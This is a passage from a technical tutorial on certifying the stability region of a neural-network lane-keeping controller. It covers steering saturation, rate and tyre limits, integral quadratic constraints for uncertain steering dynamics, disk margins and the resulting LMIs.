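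The LMI can fail even when the car would return to its lane from any distance. A quadratic Lyapunov function that satisfies such an LMI proves exponential convergence, in which the error shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step. Limited steering cannot achieve that from arbitrarily far away. In the one-variable loop $\dot x=-\operatorname{sat}(kx)$ with a limit of 1, the state moves towards zero at a speed of at most 1, so doubling a large distance roughly doubles the time to return. With $V=x^2$, the rate of change is $-2x\operatorname{sat}(kx)$, which is negative for every nonzero $x$, so the state still returns from any starting point. But far from zero the size of this rate grows only in proportion to $|x|$, and no quadratic bound can show such a slow decrease.

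Cristofaro and Zaccarian (2026), in *Nonquadratic global asymptotic stability certificates for saturated linear feedbacks*, use this example and recall that a bounded input can make a linear system converge exponentially from every state only if the system does so with no input. Convergence without an exponential rate is possible if no part of the uncontrolled motion grows exponentially, which is true of the car. To prove it, they include in the Lyapunov function the part of the command that the limit cuts off. Their condition on the uncontrolled system allows a double zero eigenvalue like the car's, but their method is for linear controllers in continuous time.

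Sampling makes a real difference here. On time scales longer than the tyres' fraction of a second, the car behaves roughly like a double integrator: steering changes the heading at a steady rate, and heading changes the offset at a steady rate. In continuous time, any linear feedback that stabilises a double integrator for small errors also stabilises it for large ones, even with saturation. Yang, Stoorvogel and Saberi (2011), in *Global stabilization of the discrete-time double integrator*, show that this is false for the sampled version

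$$x_1^+=x_1+x_2,\qquad x_2^+=x_2+\operatorname{sat}(f_1x_1+f_2x_2),$$

where the plus sign marks the next step and the limit is 1. Take $f_1=-1$ and $f_2=-1.2$. Small errors die out, shrinking by about a tenth per step. But from $x_1=-1.5$ and $x_2=3$ the command is −2.1, which the limit cuts to −1. The input stays at −1 for six steps, then at +1 for six, and the state is back where it started. The offset $x_1$ swings between −4.5 and 4.5 forever. By their theorem, changing $f_2$ to −1.6 removes every such cycle and makes the loop converge from all starting states.

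A steering policy that works near the lane centre could therefore keep oscillating in a similar way further out. The local sector avoids this problem by restricting the claim to states whose commands stay within the command bound.

### A scalar example

How much the local sector can prove is easiest to see with a single state. Let

$$x^+=1.1x+\operatorname{sat}(-0.5x),$$

with a limit of 0.5. Left alone, $x$ grows by 10% per step. The controller asks for a correction of half of $x$, which would leave $0.6x$, but saturation acts once $|x|$ exceeds 1.

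We can write the saturated correction as $-0.5sx$, where $s$ lies between $\alpha$ and 1. The next state is then $(1.1-0.5s)x$, which is smaller in magnitude than $x$ exactly when $s>0.2$. The proof therefore works for any lower slope $\alpha$ above 0.2, which means any command bound below $0.5/0.2=2.5$. Since the command is half of $x$, the proof certifies every $|x|$ below 5. An analysis limited to unsaturated commands would certify $|x|$ only up to 1.

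This answer is exact. At $x=5$ the state grows to 5.5, the largest possible correction brings it back to 5, and it stays there. From 4.9 it moves to 4.89, and from 5.1 to 5.11. Convergence near the edge is slow. From 4.9 the state needs 39 steps to get below 1, and then it shrinks by 40% per step.

With a single state, the sector bound adds no conservatism because each distance from zero has only one command, up to sign. The lowest gain the sector allows actually occurs at the edge of the interval, and every state closer to zero has a higher gain. The certified set can only be an interval, which is also the shape of the true region of attraction.

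### What is lost in four dimensions

Many states of the car produce the same steering command. A small offset with a large heading error may need as much steering as a large offset with no heading error. The sector allows the lowest gain at every state in the region, including those where the command is 5 degrees and the real steering delivers it in full. As with tanh, the sector also lets the gain change from step to step, between 84% and 100% if $\alpha=0.84$.

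The ellipsoid may also leave out much of the true region if that region has corners or extends far in some directions.

The size of the loss depends on the system. *Conservativity of Ellipsoidal Stability Regions Estimates for Input Saturated Linear Systems* (Gomes da Silva, Tarbouriech and Reginatto, 2002) compares three models of saturation on a system with two states and two saturating inputs. The sector model gave an ellipse with half-axes of about 231 and 236. These are less than a tenth shorter than the half-axes of about 250 given by a model that lets each input's gain vary between a minimum and 1 and checks every combination of the extremes. The saturated loop has another equilibrium 258 from the origin, so no certified ellipse could reach further than that in its direction.

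The remaining model was exact. It divided the plane into regions according to which inputs were saturated and used the true equations in each. It gave half-axes of only 41 and 60, because turning these equations into solvable inequalities lost far more accuracy than the sector bound did.

Johansson also divides the state space by saturation, into one part for each limit and one in between, but gives each part its own quadratic function and joins the functions continuously at the borders. In a two-state example with an unstable system, the resulting region matched the true one very closely. Its edges in the saturated parts were parabolas, which an ellipse can't reproduce. The method doesn't carry over directly to a neural policy, because the borders are then the curved surfaces where the network's output is exactly plus or minus 30 degrees, rather than the straight borders of a linear controller.

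### The dead-zone form

Another approach keeps the quadratic Lyapunov function but describes saturation using the dead zone, $\operatorname{dz}(u)=u-\operatorname{sat}(u)$, which is the part of the command that saturation cuts off. The dead zone is zero for commands within the limit. With a 30-degree limit, it is 10 degrees for a 40-degree command.

Rewriting the loop this way achieves nothing by itself, since $\operatorname{dz}(u)\operatorname{sat}(u)\ge0$ is the global sector again. The improvement comes from the generalised sector condition. Choose any row of numbers $H$, which acts as a fictitious linear controller with command $Hx$. At every state where $|Hx|\le u_{\max}$,

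$$\operatorname{dz}(u)\,\bigl(\operatorname{sat}(u)-Hx\bigr)\ge0 .$$

If $u$ is within the limit, the dead zone is zero. If $u$ is above the limit, the dead zone is positive and $\operatorname{sat}(u)=u_{\max}$, which is at least $Hx$. If $u$ is below the negative limit, both factors change sign. The saturated command therefore always lies between the real command and the fictitious one.

*Control Design under Actuator Saturation and Multi-Rate Sampling* (2022) states this condition for commands $u$ of any size. It needs no bound on the command, so the overestimate from interval bound propagation does not affect it. It requires only that $|Hx|$ stay within the limit throughout the certified region, and the solver can choose $H$ to make that region as large as possible.

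In the scalar example, the fictitious controller is $hx$. The proof requires both controllers to shrink the state, so $h$ must be below −0.1. The bound $|hx|\le0.5$ then gives $|x|<5$, which is again the exact answer. For a linear policy, setting $Hx=\alpha u$ reduces the generalised condition to the local sector, so the generalised condition can never do worse. *Further results on the maximal contractively invariant ellipsoid of discrete-time linear systems* cites a stronger result for linear controllers with one input: a test based on the same in-between idea is necessary and sufficient for $V$ to decrease everywhere in a given ellipsoid.

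La Bella and colleagues show that, for a linear controller, searching for $H$ and the Lyapunov matrix together is an LMI problem that no longer requires the uncontrolled system to be stable. When the steering policy's 64 tanh constraints are included, the unknown multiplier $\lambda_s$ multiplies the unknown $H$, which makes the conditions nonlinear. One workaround is to fix $\lambda_s$, solve the LMIs for the other unknowns, and repeat over a range of $\lambda_s$ values.

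The condition cannot replace the sectors of the tanh functions. At an input of 0.5, tanh outputs 0.462, which is 0.038 less than the input, so the condition would hold only if $Hx$ were at most 0.462. However, $Hx$ may be as large as 1. La Bella and colleagues handle such curves by writing each as a saturation minus a remainder and giving the remainder its own sector.

### Saturation as two ReLU units

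ReLU units can reproduce saturation without any error:

$$\operatorname{sat}(u)=\operatorname{ReLU}\bigl(2u_{\max}-\operatorname{ReLU}(u_{\max}-u)\bigr)-u_{\max}.$$

For a command of 40 degrees, the inner unit outputs 0 and the outer unit outputs 60, so the result is 30. For −40 degrees, the inner unit outputs 70 and the outer unit outputs 0, so the result is −30. The limit becomes two extra layers at the end of the network, so a tool that can analyse ReLU networks can handle it without special treatment.

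*Reach-SDP* (2020) writes the input limit as two extra ReLU layers when it computes which states a neural loop can reach in a given number of steps. It then replaces each ReLU with quadratic constraints, which lose some information. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023) computes which states can lead to a given set. It represents each ReLU exactly, so the two extra layers do not reduce its accuracy.

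In a Lyapunov proof with sector bounds, the ReLU form is worse. At zero command both units operate on their sloping part, and each has a local sector from $\alpha = u_{\max}/\bar u$ to 1 around that point. The two gains multiply, so the bounds allow an overall gain as low as $\alpha^2$, which is 0.71 for $\alpha=0.84$. The ReLU form is worth using only with constraints that capture more of the ReLU's shape than a sector does.

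### Building the limit into the policy

The designer can also build the limit into the network. In their imitation-learning paper, Yin and colleagues impose the 30-degree limit on the expert that the network copies, and suggest a tanh on the output layer if the network's own output must be limited. A policy that outputs $u_{\max}\tanh(v)$ can never exceed 30 degrees, so it needs no separate saturation term. But the tanh still needs a sector bound, which is looser than the bound for a plain cut-off because tanh starts to flatten well before the limit. If $u_{\max}v$ can reach 35.6 degrees, the sector's lower slope is 0.70 for the tanh and 0.84 for a plain cut-off.

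*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) puts a hard saturation inside the controller. It could instead have penalised excessive commands during training and then checked the limit with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all hold. The paper rejects this option because the check takes much more computation and the penalty diverts training from stability. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) accepts either a saturated output or a separate proof that commands stay within the limit on a bounded set of states. Showing that the command bound is below $u_{\max}$ is such a proof.

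### Rate and torque limits

All of these methods assume that the wheel angle depends only on the current command. This assumption fails when there is a limit on how fast the wheels can turn. Suppose the front wheels can turn at most 20 degrees per second, or 0.4 degrees per time step. If the command jumps from 0 to 5 degrees, the wheels are at 0.4 degrees after one step, a gain of 0.08. If the command drops to −1 degree while the wheels are at 4 degrees, they are still at 3.6 degrees one step later, so the gain is negative. When the command is zero and the wheel angle is not, no gain relates the two, so no sector can contain this behaviour.

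The remedy is to add the wheel angle $\theta$ to the state. With $r$ for the largest change per step,

$$\theta^+=\theta+\operatorname{sat}_r(u-\theta).$$

The saturation in this equation has no memory, so it has a local sector whose lower slope is $r$ divided by the largest possible gap between command and wheel angle. If commands and wheel angles both range up to 25.7 degrees, the gap can reach 51.4 degrees and the slope is only $0.4/51.4$, or about 0.008. The proof would then have to cover steering with a time constant of two and a half seconds, during which the car travels 70 metres. A useful certificate would need a much smaller bound on the gap, or the generalised sector condition.

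Under a torque limit, the largest angle that the steering motor can hold varies with load, speed and slip, because these affect how hard the tyres push the wheels back towards the direction of travel. If the analyst can find the smallest such angle over the whole certified region, using it as $u_{\max}$ gives a valid lower slope. This bound does not cover how quickly the motor reaches an angle, which depends on the torque left over after resisting the tyres. Modelling that needs extra states, as the rate limit does.

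Yin and colleagues model only the angle limit. Their allowance for steering error doesn't cover a rate limit like this one either, because when the command jumps to 5 degrees, the error after one step is 92% of that command.

### The 30-degree limit and the tyres

At 28 m/s the tyres give out long before the steering reaches 30 degrees. The front axle carries the share $b/(a+b)$ of the car's weight:

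$$1670\times9.81\times\frac{1.70}{2.69}\approx10{,}400\ \text{N}.$$

With a friction coefficient of 1, typical of good dry asphalt, the front tyres can produce a sideways force of at most about 10.4 kN, equal to the load they carry. The linear tyre model has no such limit. It multiplies the slip angle by 123,200 N/rad, so its force reaches 10.4 kN at 0.084 radians, or 4.8 degrees. Real tyres deviate from the linear model at smaller angles because their force levels off gradually. The rear axle carries 6.0 kN, and the linear model reaches its force limit at a slip angle of 3.3 degrees. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the force limits and the slip angles at which the linear model reaches them halve.

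When a car is travelling parallel to its lane, the front slip angle equals the steering angle. At 30 degrees, the model therefore predicts a front force of about 64 kN, six times what the tyres can deliver, and a sideways acceleration of nearly four times gravity. A steering angle of 30 degrees is reasonable in a car park, where the car moves in the direction its front wheels point and the slip angle stays small.

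In general the front slip angle in the lateral error model is

$$u+e_\theta-\frac{\dot e+a\,\dot e_\theta}{U},$$

so a large command does no harm if the car is already moving in the direction of its front wheels. But any state in the certified region where this expression exceeds 0.084 radians lies outside the range of the tyre model, even on a dry road, whatever the LMIs prove about it.

A software limit of about 4.8 degrees at this speed would help keep the slip small, but it would also widen the sector. For the two-neuron network, whose commands are bounded by 25.7 degrees, the lower slope would fall from 1 to 0.19. The policy would have to learn to give smaller commands for the proof to still hold.

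The alternative is to bound the tyre forces with a sector too, since they also rise and then flatten. Suppose the front force levels off at 10.4 kN and the slip angle stays below 10 degrees, where the linear model predicts 21.5 kN. The sector's lower slope is then 0.48 times the linear model's slope. The proof would have to cover front forces down to about half of what the linear model predicts, and the rear tyres would need a similar sector.

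## Modelling unknown steering dynamics as a norm-bounded term

The computer sends a saturated steering command, but the wheels may not follow it exactly. The motor, gears and rods between them flex, lag and rub in ways nobody knows precisely. The proof represents these effects as one unknown system and requires little more than a limit on that system's size.

### Where the error enters the loop

In the loop that Yin and colleagues analyse, the saturated command $p=\operatorname{sat}(u)$ goes straight to the wheels and also drives the unknown block $\Delta$, whose output $q$ adds to it:

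$$q=\Delta(p),\qquad \text{wheel angle}=p+q .$$

This is called norm-bounded input uncertainty because the only limit on the block is that its gain is at most 0.1. For a steady command of 10 degrees, the wheels can settle anywhere between 9 and 11 degrees.

Because the block comes after the saturation, the 30-degree limit applies to the command and not to the wheels, which can settle anywhere from 27 to 33 degrees under a steady command at the limit. The two reductions in gain also multiply. If saturation can remove 16% of the steering, as in the two-neuron example at $\delta=1.4$, and the mechanism can remove 10% of what remains, the proof has to cover a gain as low as $0.84\times0.9\approx0.76$.

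In the opposite order, with the error applied before saturation, saturation would hide some of the error. A 40-degree command reduced by a tenth would still be 36 degrees, so wheels limited to 30 degrees would still reach 30. Yin and colleagues chose the order that suits a car whose software limits the command, but a car with a mechanical stop at the wheels would need the opposite order.

### From a gain bound to a hard IQC

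The LMI needs an inequality relating $p$ and $q$. A signal's energy is the sum of its squared values, which is assumed to be finite for the command sequence. By Parseval's theorem, this energy equals the sum of the energies of the signal's frequency components. The block scales the amplitude of each component by at most 0.1, so the energy of $q$ is at most 0.01 times that of $p$.

That compares the totals over all time, but the proof needs the comparison at every step. Stop the command after step $K$ by setting it to zero from then on. The block can't react to the future, so its output up to step $K$ stays the same. That part of the output has no more energy than the whole output, which in turn has at most 0.01 times the energy of the shortened command. Hence

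$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\bigl(0.01\,p_k^2-q_k^2\bigr)\ge0\quad\text{for every }K .$$

This is a hard IQC. In matrix form, with a non-negative unknown $\lambda_\Delta$, each term is

$$\begin{pmatrix}p_k\\q_k\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\begin{pmatrix}0.01\lambda_\Delta&0\\0&-\lambda_\Delta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}p_k\\q_k\end{pmatrix}.$$

The IQC literature calls the whole matrix a multiplier. It adds one unknown and one variable, $q$, to the LMI, and no states.

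Individual terms in the sum can be negative. Suppose the mechanism adds an echo equal to one tenth of the previous command, and the command is 10 degrees at the first step and zero afterwards. The first term is $0.01\times100-0=1$. At the second step the echo is 1 degree, so the term is $0-1^2=-1$ and the sum returns to zero.

This changes what the Lyapunov function does. Once the non-negative contributions of the tanh functions and the saturation drop out, adding up the LMI's inequality from the start gives

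$$V_{K+1}+\lambda_\Delta\sum_{k=0}^{K}\bigl(0.01\,p_k^2-q_k^2\bigr)\le V_0 .$$

$V$ may now rise for a step or two while the delayed response of the unknown steering dynamics arrives, but it never exceeds its starting value. The state therefore stays in the ellipsoid, where the sector bounds hold.

### Hard and soft constraints

An IQC that holds only for the sum over all time is called soft. A soft IQC would not be enough for the argument above, because the partial sum could be negative at some step, $V$ could then rise above 1, and the state could leave the region where the local sectors are valid.

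Whether a constraint is hard or soft can depend on how the analyst writes it. Suppose the constraint compares the error with the previous command instead of the current one, using terms $0.01p_{k-1}^2-q_k^2$. The sum over all time is unchanged, because shifting $p$ by one step preserves its energy. But if the mechanism oversteers by 10%, a 10-degree command at the first step produces a 1-degree error with no previous command to offset it, so the first term is −1. The constraint is therefore soft but not hard, although it comes from the same frequency-domain bound. *Conditions for the equivalence between IQC and graph separation stability results* (2017) makes the general point that every time-domain version of a frequency-domain constraint is soft, and only some are also hard.

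That paper also notes that a hard version always exists for a positive-negative multiplier, meaning one with a positive upper-left block and a negative lower-right block. The steering multiplier meets this condition because those blocks are 0.01 and −1. *Scaled Graph Containment for Feedback Stability* (2026) proves that soft and hard constraints are equivalent for constant multipliers of this kind.

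More elaborate multipliers are less convenient. *Reachability Analysis Using Dissipation Inequalities For Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2018) works with soft constraints directly, partly because a hard version may not exist and partly because using one can make the result more conservative. Yin and colleagues use hard constraints but mention that their method could also handle soft ones.

### Errors that vary with time

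The inequality does not require $\Delta$ to be linear or time-invariant. It holds even for a mechanism whose gain switches between 0.9 and 1.1 at every step, or depends on the steering angle, as long as the error's energy never exceeds 1% of the command's. A certificate that uses the constant multiplier therefore covers all such mechanisms. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) uses the same constraint to extend a classical robustness measure to nonlinear and time-varying errors.

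The wider coverage can make the certified region smaller than it needs to be if the real error is time-invariant. Frequency-dependent multipliers win some of this back. Passing $p$ and $q$ through the same stable filter $D$ gives another valid input and output of the same linear time-invariant block, so

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\bigl(0.01\,(Dp)_k^2-(Dq)_k^2\bigr)\ge0$$

also holds, whatever the filter. A block whose gain flips from step to step can violate it. The solver can choose among filters by combining a few fixed ones with unknown weights. A filter with one pole adds two states to the proof, one for $p$ and one for $q$. *Stability analysis by dynamic dissipation inequalities* (2018) calls such multipliers "much more powerful" than constant ones.

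The filters would not help here if the policy were linear and the steering did not saturate. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) shows that once the gain bound exceeds the loop's limit, some linear time-invariant error destabilises the loop, so allowing nonlinear and time-varying errors as well does not lower that limit. The filters can help with the neural policy because its proof combines the steering error with 65 other constraints, and a filter can change their relative weight with frequency.

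### The bound as gain and phase

At each frequency, the mechanism multiplies the command by a complex number $f=1+\Delta$, whose size is the gain and whose angle is the phase shift. The bound keeps $f$ inside a disk of radius 0.1 around 1, so the gain lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The largest phase shift is $\arcsin 0.1$, or 5.7 degrees, and occurs where a line from the origin is tangent to the disk.

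These two extremes can't occur together, since a mechanism that loses 10% of the gain is already at the edge of the disk, and any phase shift would take it outside. But the disk does contain many combinations of smaller gain and phase changes, and a loop that tolerates each change alone may not tolerate both at once. Seiler and colleagues give an example of a loop that tolerates a 3.6-fold gain increase alone or 29.1 degrees of phase shift alone, but is destabilised by a 23% gain increase together with a 23-degree phase shift.

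They warn that automated design over a rich class of controllers can improve both separate figures while making the combined one worse. Neural networks are a very rich class, so the combined test is the right one for a neural steering policy.

### The disk margin and flight control

The disk margin is the size of the largest disk of factors $f$ that a loop can tolerate. Seiler and colleagues define a family of disks by a size $\alpha$ and a skew $\sigma$:

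$$f=\frac{1+\frac{1-\sigma}{2}\delta}{1-\frac{1+\sigma}{2}\delta},\qquad |\delta|<\alpha .$$

(Here $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are not the sector slope and the bound on the tanh inputs.) Setting $\sigma=-1$ gives $f=1+\delta$, the steering block. For a linear loop, the margin is $1/\lVert T\rVert_\infty$, where $T$ maps an error added at the wheels to the steering command it produces after going around the loop, and $\lVert T\rVert_\infty$ is the largest gain of $T$ over all frequencies. A bound of 0.1 requires only that this gain stay below 10.

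Setting $\sigma=0$ gives a balanced disk, in which the gain can rise or fall by the same factor. Flight-control requirements usually give this factor in decibels, where 6 dB is a factor of two. *Achieving the Best Compromise between Stability Margins and Disturbance Rejection Performance* (Mansur, Lusardi and colleagues, 2009) cites a standard that calls for margins of 6 dB in gain and 45 degrees in phase, which may drop by up to half when the aircraft's response is very uncertain.

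| | Gain | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Steering block with bound 0.1 | −0.9 to +0.8 dB | 5.7° |
| Neural controller for a flexible rod on a cart (Junnarkar and colleagues) | ±3 dB | 20° |
| Flight control, large uncertainty | 3 dB | 22.5° |
| Flight control, standard | 6 dB | 45° |

The steering bound is small by these standards and closer to a flight controller's worst-case margin. *Overcoming Fundamental Control Limitations in Powered Descent Flight* (2026) reports nominal margins well above 6 dB at the controller's output to the vehicle, but under the worst conditions the margin falls to about 2 dB there and about 1 dB at the sensors.

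The figures differ in kind, though. The flight standards treat gain and phase separately, while the steering block allows both to change at once. And 0.1 is an assumption that goes into the proof. The policy's real margin may be much larger. To look for it, an analyst can raise the bound until the LMIs fail, much as Junnarkar and colleagues suggest finding the largest $\alpha$ by bisection. (They also train networks to meet a chosen margin.)

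Simply raising the bound cannot reach the flight standard. A doubled gain is an error of 100%, and a block with a bound of 1 also contains $f=0$, which is no steering at all. The balanced disk avoids this. With $\alpha=2/3$ it runs from half the gain to double, and its constraint is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Bigl(\tfrac49\bigl(p_k+\tfrac12q_k\bigr)^2-q_k^2\Bigr)\ge0 .$$

Both $q=p$ and $q=-p/2$ make each term zero, and $q=-p$ violates the constraint. The phase allowance is 37 degrees, so a 45-degree allowance would need a slightly larger disk.

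Margins affect handling as well as stability. Mansur and colleagues flew a helicopter with two controllers, one designed with relaxed margin requirements to reject gusts better. Two pilots found the relaxed-margin controller nervous, with a slight tendency to over-control.

### Delays and lags outside the bound

A flat bound of 0.1 works for a mechanism that is slightly too strong or too weak, but poorly for a slow one. Suppose the wheels follow the command perfectly but one sample late, so that $q_k=p_{k-1}-p_k$. At frequency $\omega$ this error has a gain of $2\sin(0.01\omega)$, which passes 0.1 at 5 rad/s. The fastest command the computer can issue, at 157 rad/s, changes sign at every step. The delayed copy therefore has the wrong sign, and the error is twice the command, or 20 times the bound.

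A delay of two or more samples also reaches a gain of 2, at a lower frequency, so the set contains no delay of a whole number of samples, however small its effect on slow steering. With a delay of a fraction of a sample, the average wheel angle over a step is a mixture of the current and previous commands. Judged by this average, only delays up to a twentieth of a sample, or 1 ms, fit within the bound.

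Because of this gap in the set, a loop that looks robust can be unstable. Take the scalar system $x^+=1.1x+u$ with the controller $u=-1.1x$, which removes the whole deviation in one step. A constant 10% steering error leaves at most 11% of the deviation after a step, so the loop looks very robust. With a one-sample delay, the loop becomes $x_{k+1}=1.1x_k-1.1x_{k-1}$, which oscillates with an amplitude that grows by about 5% per step.

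A lag behaves similarly. Let the wheels approach the command with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. The error's gain is

$$\left|\frac{1}{1+0.1j\omega}-1\right|=\frac{0.1\,\omega}{\sqrt{1+0.01\,\omega^2}},$$

which passes 0.1 at about 1 rad/s and approaches 1 at high frequencies. A steering motion at 1 rad/s takes more than six seconds per cycle. Any quicker correction is outside the bound.

The set leaves out some errors at low frequencies too. A wheel misaligned by 0.2 degrees produces an error even when the command is zero, which violates the constraint. Half a degree of free play is 5% of a 10-degree command but 25% of a 2-degree one, and most steering commands at 28 m/s are small. Uncertainty in speed or mass affects the matrices of the car model, so it needs separate treatment.

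### A frequency weight

Most models are accurate for slow motions and poor for fast ones. For example, a helicopter model by Mansur and colleagues matched the yaw flight data well between 1.5 and 4.5 rad/s. At 17 to 19 rad/s, the frequencies that set the gain margin, the model was inaccurate because it lacked one of the aircraft's dynamic modes. It predicted a gain margin of 13.2 dB, but the flight data gave 5.5 dB.

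The remedy is to let the allowed error grow with frequency. Replace the fixed number 0.1 with the gain of a known filter $W$, called a weight, and require

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\bigl(r_k^2-q_k^2\bigr)\ge0,\qquad r=Wp .$$

A suitable weight for the car can be built from the two errors. Write $z^{-1}$ for a delay of one sample. The delay's error has the gain of $1-z^{-1}$. In sampled form, a 0.1-second lag closes 18% of the remaining gap at each step, and its error has the gain of $(1-z^{-1})/(1-0.819z^{-1})$. Multiplying this second filter by 1.82 makes it large enough to cover the delay as well. Its gain at zero frequency is still zero, which would forbid any steady error, so the last step is to shift the numerator slightly and adjust the factor:

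$$W(z)=1.83\,\frac{1-0.99z^{-1}}{1-0.819z^{-1}} .$$

| Frequency | Error gain, one-sample delay | Error gain, 0.1 s lag (sampled) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 rad/s | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 5 rad/s | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 20 rad/s | 0.40 | 0.99 | 1.80 |
| 157 rad/s | 2.00 | 1.10 | 2.00 |

The weight never falls below 0.1, so the new set contains the old one. It also contains the delay and the lag in series. The proof needs one more state, $\psi^+=0.819\psi+p$, with $r=1.83(p-0.171\psi)$.

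This coverage restricts the policy at high frequencies. Above 5.7 rad/s the weight exceeds 1, so the permitted error can cancel the command or reverse it. A linear policy would pass only if the gain of $T$ stayed below $1/|W|$ at every frequency. That limit is below 1 from 5.7 rad/s upwards and is 0.56 at 20 rad/s, so a policy that relies on fast corrections would fail. Yin and colleagues found a certificate for the flat bound, and a certificate for the weighted bound would need new LMIs.

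There are two ways to reduce the cost. If the delay or lag is known, it belongs in the model as an extra state, such as the previous command, and the block then has to cover only the remaining uncertainty. The other way is to use more of what is known about the error. Pfifer and Seiler (2015), in *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems*, observe that a delay's error always lies on a circle of radius 1 around −1, because a delay doesn't change a signal's size. A lag never amplifies, so its error lies on or inside the same circle. For a mechanism that can also oversteer by up to 10%, the matching constraint is

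$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\bigl(1.21\,p_k^2-(p_k+q_k)^2\bigr)\ge0 .$$

With its own multiplier, it rules out mechanisms that turn the wheels three times as far as commanded, which the weight alone would allow at high frequencies.

Pfifer and Seiler also give a ready-made weight for a continuous-time delay $\tau$. With $y=s\tau$, it is

$$\phi=\frac{2y^2+7y+0.000002}{y^2+4.5y+7.1} .$$

Over most of the low-frequency range, its gain is about $0.986\,\omega\tau$, slightly less than the delay's $\omega\tau$, so anyone using it in a proof should scale it up by 1.5%.

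### The scalar example with uncertain steering

The scalar loop from the previous section shows what the flat 10% bound costs. With the error included it reads

$$x^+=1.1x+p+q,\qquad p=\operatorname{sat}(-0.5x),$$

with a limit of 0.5. Saturation leaves a gain $s$ between the lower slope and 1. In the worst case the mechanism then loses another tenth, so the next state is $(1.1-0.45s)x$. This is smaller in magnitude than $x$ when $s$ exceeds $0.2/0.9=0.222$, where before it had to exceed 0.2. The largest permitted command falls from 2.5 to 2.25, and the certified interval shrinks from $|x|<5$ to $|x|<4.5$.

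That calculation treats the error as a simple loss of gain, but the result holds for every error the IQC allows, including those with memory. With $V=x^2$ and $\lambda_\Delta=90$, the inequalities hold for all $|x|<4.5$. This interval is exact because at $x=4.5$ the state grows to 4.95 and a correction of 0.45 brings it back to 4.5, where it stays.

The same loop tolerates much larger errors near zero. Without saturation, the largest gain of $T$ is 1.25, so the loop stays stable for any error up to 80%. The 10% error matters at the edge of the interval, where the full correction was only just enough. If the error came before the saturation, a constant 10% loss would have no effect even there. At $x=5$, the controller commands 2.5 and the mechanism passes on 2.25, but the limit cuts either value to 0.5.

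### Starting from rest

The derivation of the IQC assumed that the block's output depends only on commands from step 0 onwards. Yin and colleagues make this assumption by requiring that zero input gives zero output and that any internal state of $\Delta$ starts at zero. This is harmless for filters that exist only in the proof, such as $\psi$ or the stored tanh values, because the analyst can choose their initial states to suit the proof. But the steering mechanism is physical, so its state when the controller switches on depends on what the driver was doing and may not be zero.

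Suppose the driver is holding the wheels at 3 degrees through a lane change when lane keeping takes over. If the steering error is a tenth of a lagged copy of the command, and that copy starts at 3 degrees, the error at the first step is 0.3 degrees even if the policy commands zero. The sum in the IQC then starts negative, and the guarantee for the ellipsoid no longer applies as stated.

A weaker guarantee still holds if the analyst can bound the effect. Let $E_0$ be the largest amount by which the sum can fall below zero, given the mechanism's state at switch-on. The Lyapunov argument then gives $V\le V_0+\lambda_\Delta E_0$ at all later times, so the car is safe if it starts where $V_0+\lambda_\Delta E_0\le1$.

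In the scalar example, suppose the error is a tenth of the correction, lagged by a time constant of five steps, and the steering has been at its limit for a long time before switch-on. Then $E_0=0.0138$, and the certified interval shrinks from 4.5 to 4.36. The loss is small, but computing it requires a model of the mechanism's memory, which the norm bound was meant to make unnecessary. A simpler precaution is to engage lane keeping only when the wheels have been close to straight for longer than the mechanism takes to settle.

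## Computing the certified region

The tanh functions, the steering limit and the steering error each have a quadratic constraint. Certifying a region requires a Lyapunov function that decreases whenever all of these constraints hold, and an ellipsoid small enough for the local sectors to be valid inside it. The robust stability theorem of Yin and colleagues expresses each requirement as an LMI.

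### The two LMIs

Let $\zeta$ contain the four car states $x$ and any states that the constraints store, such as each neuron's previous value of $v-w$. The Lyapunov function is $V(\zeta)=\zeta^\top P\zeta$, and $\zeta^+$ is the state one step later. With local sectors for the tanh functions, the first LMI requires

$$\begin{aligned}V(\zeta^+)-V(\zeta)&+\sum_{i=1}^{64}\lambda_i(w_i-\alpha_iv_i)(v_i-w_i)\\&+\lambda_s(u_{\text{sat}}-\alpha_su)(u-u_{\text{sat}})+\lambda_\Delta(0.01\,u_{\text{sat}}^2-q^2)<0\end{aligned}$$

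for every combination of $\zeta$, $w$, $u_{\text{sat}}$ and $q$ except all zeros. The car model supplies $x^+=Ax+B(u_{\text{sat}}+q)$, and the network's weights supply $u$ and every $v_i$, so the left side is a quadratic expression in 4 + 64 + 1 + 1 = 70 variables. The LMI is therefore a matrix with 70 rows that must be negative definite. Its unknowns are the ten entries of $P$ and 66 multipliers. The off-by-one constraint adds one more term and one more multiplier per neuron, and the 64 stored states bring the matrix to 134 rows.

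The second LMI keeps the ellipsoid $V\le1$ inside the region where the sectors hold. It consists of 32 small matrices, one for each neuron in the first layer:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\delta^2&W_i\\W_i^\top&P\end{pmatrix}\succeq0,\qquad i=1,\dots,32,$$

where $W_i$ is row $i$ of $W^1$, followed by zeros if there are stored states, and the symbol means that no eigenvalue is negative. The condition is equivalent to $W_iP^{-1}W_i^\top\le\delta^2$. The square root of the left side is the largest input that neuron $i$ can receive from any state in the ellipsoid, so no input exceeds $\delta$.

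The two-neuron network from earlier shows the effect. Its first neuron multiplies the offset by 0.3 and the heading error by 2. Suppose $\delta=0.6$ and the ellipse is aligned with the axes, reaching 1.5 m in offset and $r$ radians in heading error. Keeping the first neuron within its limit requires $0.3^2\times1.5^2+2^2r^2\le0.36$, so $r$ can be at most 0.198 radians, or 11.4 degrees. The second neuron is far from its limit. A tilted ellipse could reach further, because an offset to one side and a heading error back towards the lane centre partly cancel in the first neuron.

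The same kind of matrix can be used for any other assumption that holds only for some states. In a pendulum example, Yin and colleagues bound the curve $\theta-\sin\theta$ by a sector with slopes 0 and 0.087. This bound is valid only while the angle $\theta$ is within 0.73 radians of zero, so they also check that the ellipsoid stays within that range.

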